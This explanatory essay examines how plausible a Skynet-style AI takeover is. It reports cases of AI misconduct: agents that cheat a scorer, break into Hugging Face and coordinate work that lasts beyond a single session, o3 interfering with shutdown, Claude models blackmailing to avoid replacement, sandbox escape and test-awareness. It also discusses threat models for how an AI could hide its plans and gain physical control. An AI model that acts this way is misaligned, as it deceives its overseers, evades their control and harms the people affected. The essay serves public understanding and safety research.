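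Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, writes in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating of six months earlier. In August she expected that agents would probably be able to run a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring, and they might gain control of the company as it handed more work to AI. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, but Cotra thinks they easily could have.

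Sceptics blame the people who ran the test. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, said in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace* that OpenAI had rewarded success, relaxed some of its usual security and underestimated what the model would do. The researcher Stephen Casper told Scientific American that the system appeared to be "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour may end up helping the company defend itself.

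The motive of getting a good score fits both readings. With that motive, the agents would have had no reason to attack anyone if OpenAI had given them tasks they could do and isolated them properly. But companies train and grade agents by scores all the time, and Cohen argues that such agents will try to gain control over whatever determines their reward. These agents' attempts to fool the scorer are a crude example.

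Buckley spoke before METR published its findings, and his account leaves out some of the worst behaviour. Agents gave up their own chance of success to gather information for others, which an agent pursuing only its own task would not do. They also passed unfinished projects to one another, so the work continued after the agent that started it stopped running. The argument that AI could take over depends on agents having aims that outlast a single task, and this is the clearest evidence so far that they can develop something like them. However, these aims lasted only days, and the attack faded after OpenAI's runs ended.

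Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The scope of the investigation also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Both questions matter more to the takeover argument than what happened to Hugging Face. The incident is also not evidence about self-change in particular, since nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents altered their own weights.

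### Blackmail and shutdown on a stage

Before the break-in, people who feared a takeover relied heavily on two sets of tests from 2025. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

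In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models managed the email of a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and models from several other companies did so in about 80 per cent or more.

One objection is that the researchers staged the blackmail. They gave the model a secret it could use and few other ways to avoid being replaced, so a model trained on fiction might have been continuing the story. Anthropic itself called the set-up artificial and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. The shutdown result may also have a less alarming explanation. Most of the interference stopped when the instructions made clear which order came first, which suggests that o3 was mainly trying to finish its maths.

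The objection that the tests were staged limits what they show about how often models would resist being shut down in practice. But the tests still show that a model can resist, which is enough for the stop-button argument. The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to dismiss as staged, because OpenAI had not scripted that part.

### Better results, and models that suspect a test

Anthropic's models became much better in at least one test in 2026, even as Claude wrote more and more of the company's code. They should have become worse if each generation inherited and added to the faults of the one before. Anthropic put the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off testing environment, and counted how often they used passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's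 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

This is good evidence against the idea that harmful behaviour must build up as AI does more of the work. But people were still choosing what to train and release, so safety was one of the criteria. The result is weaker evidence about what would happen in a loop that runs without people.

Another reason for caution is that Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a test in which an early version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Such suspicion can make a large difference to behaviour. In Anthropic's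 blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was in a test.

Let a be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, m₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those, and m₂ its rate in the rest. A tester sees only the average:

a · m₁ + (1 − a) · m₂

Suppose a model's average rate of misbehaviour is 3.1 per cent and it behaves perfectly whenever it is suspicious. If it is suspicious in half the scenarios, its rate in the others is 6.2 per cent, and if it is suspicious in 96 per cent of them, its rate in the others is about 78 per cent. The 78 per cent figure is an extreme case rather than an estimate, because the 96 per cent comes from a different test and a model that considers a possibility may not believe it or act on it. But as suspicion becomes more common,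 the same low average is compatible with a higher rate of misbehaviour in the remaining scenarios.

Suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 39 per cent, because Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 even though it seems to have voiced suspicion less often. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Knowing about a test also doesn't always improve behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to fool a program because they knew it was scoring them.

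Anthropic could check its figures against what its models do in ordinary work, where they have less reason to expect a test. Choosing between new versions by the sandbox test alone would be risky, because a version that never takes a password it shouldn't would get the same score as a version that is very good at recognising tests, and Anthropic might keep either.

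## Whether the Skynet story itself affects AI systems and people

AI models learn from text that includes plot summaries, reviews and jokes about Skynet. The story might therefore make a takeover more likely, either because someone asks an agent to act it out or because models learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave. It also affects how people think about the risk.

### "Produce Skynet"

In normalocity's February 2026 Hacker News thread, the commenter latentsea predicted that Skynet would come from a joke. In about two generations of models, thousands of people would separately type "produce skynet" to amuse their friends. The agents would have "a shared understanding" of the request because they had all learned the Skynet story. They would also be better at planning and have better ways to communicate, and some would run on freely available models that refuse nothing. latentsea admitted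 to trying the joke on every new model. darkwater replied that everyone would know whom to blame, but latentsea objected that no one joker could succeed alone.

For the name "Skynet" to lead AI models to take over, they would have to know the story, treat the name as a goal, act on it instead of refusing, combine their efforts and be able to succeed.

AI models have learned the Skynet story. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a set of test questions based on science fiction, goes through the Terminator's decisions one by one, including its mistaken assumption that the first Sarah Connor in the phone book is the right one. But a model that has learned the story in this detail has also learned that Skynet is the villain and loses.

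It is less clear that a model would treat the name as a goal. "Produce Skynet" could be a request for a film script, a picture or a harmless program with a silly name. The commenter rickdeckard suspected that models already contain all the lore but do not treat it as "actionable information".

However, a model can borrow a villain's goal if its prompt suggests it has one. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a test in which they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed it with "making paperclips", the standard example of a disastrous AI goal. They find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged this goal, and think the model took it from familiar portrayals of AI. But their sentence had already implied that the model had a secret goal, and the answer it then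 wrote was harmless.

On the third condition, acting instead of refusing, latentsea has a good point. If each request has a chance p of producing a serious attempt, the chance of at least one attempt in n independent requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening on each request, the chance that it happens at least once in 5,000 independent requests is more than 99 per cent. Even a single agent can behave inconsistently. Bau Lab (2026) tested six agents that ran on OpenClaw. One of them, Ash, destroyed its own email server to protect a secret, but in another test it refused more than 14 versions of an attempt to manipulate it with hidden instructions.

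### ChaosGPT

Someone had already made a serious-sounding request of this kind in April 2023, using Auto-GPT, an early program that let a language model plan and carry out tasks. The user gave it goals that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The result was called ChaosGPT. The Decoder reported that the user had also given it the role of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", so it did not have to work out what a film title meant.

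Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons and settled on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961. It decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers with similar interests. It also recruited a second agent to help with the research, but that agent responded that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive the second agent into ignoring its instructions, failed, and went back to searching alone. By the time Vice wrote about ChaosGPT, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

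The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* concluded that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to use dangerous weapons. That is weak evidence about agents in 2026, which have broken into a real company's systems. The second agent's refusal is more relevant to latentsea's argument. Both agents ran on GPT-3.5, so they were presumably trained on the same stories, but ChaosGPT couldn't persuade the other to join in.

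### Why a shared reading is not coordination

Suppose ten agents all decide to build Skynet, and the project has ten parts. If each agent picks a part at random, the chance that they cover all ten is

10! / 10¹⁰ ≈ 0.0004

or about 0.04 per cent. Usually several agents would do the same part while others went undone. A shared goal does not tell an agent which part to take, who else is working or whether they have finished.

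People can sometimes coordinate without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place, and many chose Grand Central Station. A shared story could help AI agents coordinate in the same way if it made one choice stand out. But the films don't show an obvious first step for an agent on somebody's laptop, and they differ on whether Skynet is a central computer or a distributed system.

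Models with similar background knowledge can also behave very differently. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes five simulations in which an AI start-up put a different model in charge of each society. Claude's society was the safest, while Grok's had 180 crimes and died out within four days.

Agents can coordinate if they have a way to communicate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR. One of them wrote of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent out hundreds of assignments. Their common goal came from the test they were trying to cheat on, and they needed the message board to divide up the work. Agents attempting a Skynet-style takeover would also need a common goal and a way to divide up the work. Knowing the films might mean they had less to explain to each other, but it would not give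 them a plan or the ability to carry it out.

### Training models on different stories about AI

Stories about dangerous AI might also affect models that nobody has asked to play the villain, which would be more serious. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A model would learn from its training text that AI systems deceive people and resist shutdown, and then behave that way because it is an AI system.

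Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, at a cost of about $35,000 each, and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more models were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

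They then gave the models 4,174 two-choice questions, which Claude had written from articles and textbooks about AI safety. One question, based on the story *AI 2027*, asks the model to design its own successor and make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in the article questions, but Tice and colleagues wrote none for the textbook questions, so the textbook questions test whether what the models learned from the documents carried over to other situations.

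The table gives the percentage of harmful choices. The last column gives results on the article questions after all the models had the same post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Mostly filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Extra bad examples | 51 | 40 | 21 |
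| Extra good examples | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Extra bad examples, only in the last tenth of pretraining | 67 | 60 | 42 |

The clearest result is the benefit of good examples, which carried over to the textbook questions and lasted through post-training. The harm from bad examples is less consistent. When the model saw them throughout pretraining, they raised the rate by only 6 points on the article questions and had no effect on the others. Guessing would produce a rate of 50 per cent, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to chance. The 67 per cent in the last row is better evidence that bad examples can teach bad choices.

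After post-training, however, the model that had seen bad examples throughout pretraining made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text, 21 per cent against 34. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen many examples of it. But when the bad examples came late, the rate stayed at 42 per cent. Timing therefore seems to matter, though nobody has a clear explanation, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

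Better post-training may also make the pretraining text less important. Three published models of about the same size, none trained on the extra good examples, made harmful choices on 8, 13 and 19 per cent of the article questions when given the same instruction. The best of them did slightly better than the model trained on those examples.

These results are also weak evidence about Skynet in particular. The filter removed any document that contained the word "Skynet", but also any that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, and it flagged more than 9 per cent of the pretraining text. The fall from 45 to 31 per cent could have come from removing technical articles, news or fiction.

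Tice and colleagues also tried friendlier fiction, adding thousands of classic stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. This did not help. One possible reason is that most of a story is about other characters, scenery and plot, while the documents that worked were almost entirely about an AI's decisions. If that is right, a detailed essay on how an AI might deceive its makers could influence a model more than a *Terminator* script, much of which is about the human characters.

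A model that picks the right one of two answers to a question may still act differently when it has tools and a long task. Tice and colleagues could not test this because their models were too small. When they trained the models further on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, even the one that had seen extra good examples.

### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

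In May 2026 Anthropic wrote on X that the original source of the blackmail in its 2025 tests was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Euronews (2026) reported this as the company's belief that fictional stories had caused the behaviour.

The research behind the statement is more cautious. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly blame a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When the test made Claude an agent with email access, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI would behave. Kutasov and colleagues think it "most likely" learned this from science fiction. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that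 it was playing a different character.

They also trained models on documents about the principles Claude is meant to follow, together with new stories about well-behaved AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. This shows that such text can improve a model's behaviour, but not that the old stories caused the problem, because the training could have worked whatever the cause. Training without any fiction also worked well. After Claude learned from examples of thoughtful advice to people with ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent.

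It is unclear why positive fiction helped Claude but not the smaller models that Tice and colleagues trained. Anthropic's stories described the characters' reasons and feelings as they made decisions. Its models were also more capable, so they may have been better at applying a story to a new situation. Kutasov and colleagues are not sure which features of the stories matter. They believe it matters that the characters show good mental health, but accept that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

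Anthropic wants developers to create more positive role models for AI, because being an AI currently comes with "some concerning baggage". Its examples are the Terminator and HAL 9000, the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### The good Terminator in 1984

The most direct evidence that a model can adopt aims from the *Terminator* films comes from an experiment that Betley, Cocola and colleagues published in December 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the benevolent aims of the good Terminator, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2* and later films. Although they had not trained it to do so, the model could switch to the malevolent aims of the Terminator he plays in the first film when they told it that the year was 1984, the year in which that film is set.

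Betley and colleagues found the same kind of leap in other experiments. A model that they trained to answer with outdated names for birds began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. They explain this with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of each possible character in the light of its answers:

P(character | answers) ∝ P(answers | character) · P(character)

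Suppose a 19th-century speaker is initially 999 times less likely than a modern assistant, but 50 times as likely to give an old bird name. After two such answers, the 19th-century speaker is 2.5 times as likely as the modern assistant, and after three, 125 times as likely. Training seems to have a roughly similar effect on a language model, though the model does not literally do this calculation. It leads the model to adopt a character who would give those answers, along with that character's other traits.

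For the Terminator, one of those traits was that it changed sides. The model could have chosen a good Terminator, since *Terminator Genisys* shows one protecting Sarah Connor in 1984, and the model did not always choose the villain. Betley and colleagues say they have no general theory that predicts such generalizations. A company that searched its training data for harmful examples could therefore miss the problem, just as a filter can miss the traits that pass from a teacher model to its student.

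The experiment shows that a model's knowledge of a film can override the aims its developers trained it on. Betley and colleagues deliberately trained this model to resemble the Terminator, so the experiment does not show that ordinary assistants are close to behaving like the character. The model also only wrote answers, so it cannot show what an agent with tools would do.

### What the name does for people

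The Skynet story can help people grasp an unfamiliar risk quickly. On Hacker News, voidUpdate used it to explain why a system might resist being switched off, and most readers probably already knew the scene. Films can also affect political opinions. In a 2018 survey experiment, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Among those who had seen the most, a reminder of such films strengthened their opposition.

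The same scene can also mislead people about AI. Stephen Hawking argued that the real risk from AI is competence, not malice. He compared a highly capable AI to someone who floods an anthill while building a hydroelectric dam, without hating ants. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper on intelligence explosions with Chan and colleagues, has complained that films like *The Terminator* do not match how developers build AI. News outlets have added to the confusion by illustrating modest technical advances with stills from the films.

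The Skynet story may lead people to look for the wrong warning signs. In the Hacker News thread, lukan was reassured because a self-aware AI "is still far away", but rickdeckard had already pointed out that an AI with a badly phrased goal could treat people as an obstacle without any self-awareness. iberator made the opposite mistake, declaring that Skynet "is already out" because armies use AI to find targets and fly drones. Those are serious uses of AI, but they are not a takeover because people still give the orders.

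The films can also be too comforting, because Skynet loses to a human resistance despite having time machines and an army of robots. Bostrom describes a "good story bias" towards futures that make a good plot. A long war that people might win makes a better film than an AI that takes control before anyone notices.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, warned in *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter* (2018) that exaggerated hopes and fears, along with too much emphasis on humanlike machines, could distort public debate and affect research funding and regulation. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. It pairs the hope of dominance, in which AI gives its owners power over their enemies, with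 the fear of an AI uprising. The Skynet story combines the two, since the American military builds Skynet to win wars, though people may remember only the uprising.

In *Scary Robots*, a 2019 survey, Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan asked 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about all eight ideas. Only two, an easier life and a longer one, produced more excitement than concern. Many respondents also felt they had no control over how AI develops. The survey cannot show whether films caused this feeling, which could equally come from watching large companies make the decisions.

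Critics often worry that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts people from present harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, and present harms remained the greater worry throughout. This is good evidence against a simple trade-off between the two concerns. It is weaker evidence about politicians and journalists, whose time is limited, or about the effect of seeing the same image for forty years.

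### Does a famous warning protect us?

Some people find it reassuring that everyone knows the Skynet story. If an official proposed giving an AI control of nuclear weapons, someone in the meeting would probably bring up Skynet. Similarly, normalocity argued that nobody online was asking for an all-powerful system that people could not control.

But ChaosGPT's user asked for something very similar, and latentsea repeats the request whenever a new model comes out. The films may even have made the idea more attractive as a joke. They also do little to help people recognise a danger that looks different. A company could let agents do more and more of its research without ever deciding to build Skynet, and its staff may see each step as an ordinary way to save time.

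Companies can also fail to prevent a problem they know about and want to avoid. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that AI companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to stop their agents from taking unauthorised routes to a goal, "and they still can't do it".

A film can lead to real precautions if it points to a weakness that someone can check. In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan asked his top general whether someone could really do that. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. *The Terminator* came out the following month, but its warning was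 much harder to turn into policy.

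## What a takeover would need outside the computer

An AI system that broke into every computer in the world would still need electricity, working chips and some way to make people obey. How much physical power it would need depends on the outcome. When people debate AI "doom", some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent, but that estimate means little until he specifies which of these outcomes it covers.

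### Extinction, control and recoverable disaster

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki distinguish between these outcomes. They use a conceptual failure-mode analysis, which traces how a process could go wrong and which barriers would have to fail. They do not estimate probabilities or describe methods of attack. They argue that AI could cause a catastrophe without being conscious or hostile, but that each step towards a permanent outcome needs its own evidence. In a sudden disaster, an AI-related failure would have to cause real damage that spreads, people would have to fail to stop it, and the survivors would have to be unable to recover.

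The Sienickis distinguish three permanent outcomes. Extinction means that everyone dies. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, people lose any meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it, though they may stay healthy and even rich. A disaster that people can recover from is none of these, however many it kills. By these definitions, the war in the *Terminator* films is a recoverable disaster because the survivors win, even though three billion people die.

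A Skynet-style takeover is closest to permanent disempowerment, though narrower, because the AI has to bring it about through its own actions. It need not involve a catastrophe at all. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, E any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q the chance of avoiding all three if the catastrophe happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) · (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

If the chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent and Q is 90 per cent, the first term is only 0.5 per cent. Adding a 2 per cent chance that people permanently lose control without a catastrophe brings the total to 2.5 per cent, four-fifths of which comes from that second risk. Shelters and food stores would raise Q, but they wouldn't reduce the 2 per cent.

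The Sienickis consider five properties of an AI that acts on its own: capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. Strong results on a reasoning test are evidence of capability but provide little evidence of the other four. A brilliant system with no access to anything important may have little influence, while a mediocre one could do great harm if it controlled a power grid.

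### Conitzer's three levels

The physical requirements also depend on how far self-improvement goes. At the digital level, the lowest of Conitzer's three, a stronger version of today's AI could affect the physical world only through existing connections, so to take over it would have to work through people or through machines that people had already connected. Better computer security would help at this level, including security for the automated laboratories that companies are now building.

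An AI at the robotic level could use the factories and robots it controlled to build more factories or send out space probes. It might eventually do without human workers, which a digital-level AI could not. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. One suggestion, which Conitzer thinks was serious, was to make sure the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

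At the highest level, people could no longer understand what the AI was doing. Some people believe this can't happen because human intelligence is universal, meaning we can eventually understand anything, however slowly. Conitzer is not so sure. He imagines an alien with a poor intuition for how everyday objects move. It might correctly predict the result of every experiment and still never think of the wheel. People may have a similar problem with quantum physics. An inspector could therefore check that every part of a device designed by an AI works as described and still miss what the whole device makes possible.

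Conitzer mentions the possibility of an AI with understanding far beyond that of humans that never acts on the physical world directly. He compares this to the 1997 film *Contact*, in which aliens send humanity the plans for a device and people build it without understanding the science. Such an AI would not need robots if people were willing to build what it designed, and some probably would be if its earlier designs had cured diseases or made money.

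### Skynet's route through the military

Skynet got its weapons from a government. Real governments have given AI a more limited military role, using it to search surveillance footage, suggest targets and steer drones. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

No government has announced that it lets an AI model launch nuclear weapons. The closest precedent is Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s. It could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, but the officers still had to act. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in 2024, though Brookings'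 *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says this was not a formal agreement.

AI can still influence a nuclear decision that a person makes. It might help interpret the signals from an early-warning system or summarise intelligence about an enemy's plans. An officer with ten minutes to decide may have no other information about what is happening. The officer would formally be in control, but the quality of the decision would depend on the AI.

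Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first statement would cover a single drone strike, but the second might allow one without any human decision, depending on what counts as major. Neither explains what a person has to do to be "involved".

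Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Two months earlier, the two countries had agreed on less ambitious plans. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Nothing on the list concerns human control of weapons. A channel for incidents could help if an AI system caused an attack that looked deliberate, since each government could tell the other what it knew before responding.

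A written promise to keep humans in control would also be hard to check. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a person or a program chose a target, and a software update could change who chooses overnight. Even if both sides kept the promise, it would prevent only a takeover like Skynet's, in which a government hands over the weapons. It would not stop an AI from breaking into a command system.

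Weapons alone would not give an AI lasting control. A nuclear strike cannot make a city produce electricity or chips, and it might destroy the power supply and chips the AI was using. A threat to strike would be more useful, as long as enough people believed it and carried out the AI's orders.

### RAND's study of extinction

The most detailed attempt to work out whether an AI could kill everyone is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They then looked for counterexamples. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it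 would try.

The team examined three threats. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because there are too few to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland. The team considered a pandemic a plausible but difficult way to cause extinction. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To prevent that, an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

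People could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles. Industrial gases with a much stronger warming effect than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would need to have hundreds of millions of tonnes of them made without international monitors stopping it.

Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to cause and could not happen by accident in any of these scenarios. This is reassuring, but less so than the team's hypothesis, because the team tried to rule out all three threats and could not rule out two of them. Damage short of extinction would be easier to cause. The Sociable reports that an AI could still cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

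RAND also identified four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity. The table shows how each requirement changes if the AI needs only lasting control.

| Requirement | For extinction | For lasting control |
|---|---|---|
| An aim | Killing everyone | Any aim that control would serve |
| Physical systems | Enough to kill everyone | Enough to reward, threaten or replace people |
| Persuasion and secrecy | Until nobody can stop the killing | Until resistance can no longer succeed |
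| Survival without people | Necessary, to finish the job | Necessary only if people stop cooperating |

Lasting control is easier than extinction in every row of the table, which is the main objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such threats. It argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the country's nine million people. Once in control, an AI that wanted human extinction could bring it about by any method and at any speed.

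The comparison leaves out the German army, which was already in the country and could occupy it afterwards. An AI would need soldiers, police or robots to do the same, or enough people who would obey without them. The occupation ended after only five years because outside armies defeated Germany. A worldwide takeover would leave no free country to organise a rescue, but the AI would have to control far more people, as well as several governments with nuclear weapons.

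The Observatory also asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three threats RAND chose. This is a fair objection to any claim that extinction is impossible. But no one can assess an unspecified method, and one reader complained that the reply should have given an example.

Its point about nuclear weapons is stronger. RAND's full report took seriously the possibility that an AI could deceive officials with the authority to use them, or gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The report's only reason for not counting these as extinction threats was that it expected people to survive a nuclear winter. Requiring a person to make the final decision does not prevent deception, because the AI may have deceived that person.

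### Could an AI survive its own victory?

Socher's remark that even a factory of robots building robots would need supplies also applies to the AI itself. Its chips wear out, and its data centres need electricity, cooling and repairs. New chips depend on specialised factories in several countries, which need machines, chemicals and trained staff. A sceptic can therefore argue that an AI that destroyed its suppliers would destroy itself. If a tenth of its chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would have about a third of them left after ten years (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), though the power would probably fail long before then.

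China's experience suggests that a separate supply chain would be hard to build. Bessent said in his CNBC interview that China was trying to develop its own AI chips and was "probably many years behind". He has political reasons to say so, but even if the gap is smaller than he says, a government with enormous resources and a large skilled workforce has not caught up quickly. An AI that started with no factories or workers of its own would be in a far worse position.

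An AI's dependence on human workers is a good argument against the war in the films, in which Skynet begins by bombing the society that supplies it. It is a weaker argument against a takeover that keeps people at work. Rulers have always depended on farmers and soldiers, who often obeyed because they could not organise a refusal. Workers could use an AI's dependence against it if they knew what they were working for, agreed to stop and stopped in time.

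The Observatory suggests that an AI could use social and traditional media to change what people believe until they no longer wanted to resist. The AI could also steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use it to hire people for any physical work. Most of these workers would not need to know who was paying them, since many employees never meet their company's owners. In a British test, an agent has already used false identities to persuade a programmer to accept malicious code. Running a supply chain, however, would take thousands of people over many years.

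Large chip purchases would also attract attention. According to AsiaOne, China needs a licence to buy even Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, and in November 2026 the US government moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Officials designed these rules to slow a rival country, but the same checks on who is buying or renting chips could expose an AI hiding behind a false company.

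A defender of the Observatory also argues, in a comment below its reply, that an AI in control would be in no hurry, since it could have billions of years to carry out its plans. But waiting is risky for an AI that doesn't yet have control. If people had a 2 per cent chance of discovering its plans each month, the plans would have a 78 per cent chance of staying secret for one year (0.98¹²) but only a 9 per cent chance of staying secret for ten (0.98¹²⁰). The company that runs the AI might also replace it with a newer model while it waited.

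Socher complains that disaster stories show "incredible creativity for the attacker side, but zero creativity for the defender side", Lichtenberg reports. The Observatory's reply is open to this criticism. Banks can freeze stolen money, and investigators can use AI to look for false identities. The Sienickis describe the contest as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them:

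G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap widens when AI abilities grow faster than control, so defenders who improve just as quickly can keep it from growing. But there is no agreed scale for measuring either. The Sienickis also point out that safety depends on how large a margin control had at the start, so a widening gap can still be safe and a constant one can be dangerous.

Robots could eventually end an AI's dependence on people. A million robots that doubled in number every year would become about a billion in ten years. But if they could do every job except making their own chips, people would still control the chip supply and therefore how fast the robot population grew. An AI would be independent only when machines could do every essential job, including repairs that nobody had foreseen.

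An AI would not have to build an automated economy in secret, because companies have commercial reasons to automate mines, power stations and chip factories, and governments have military ones. As robots took over these jobs, there would be fewer workers who could refuse to do them.
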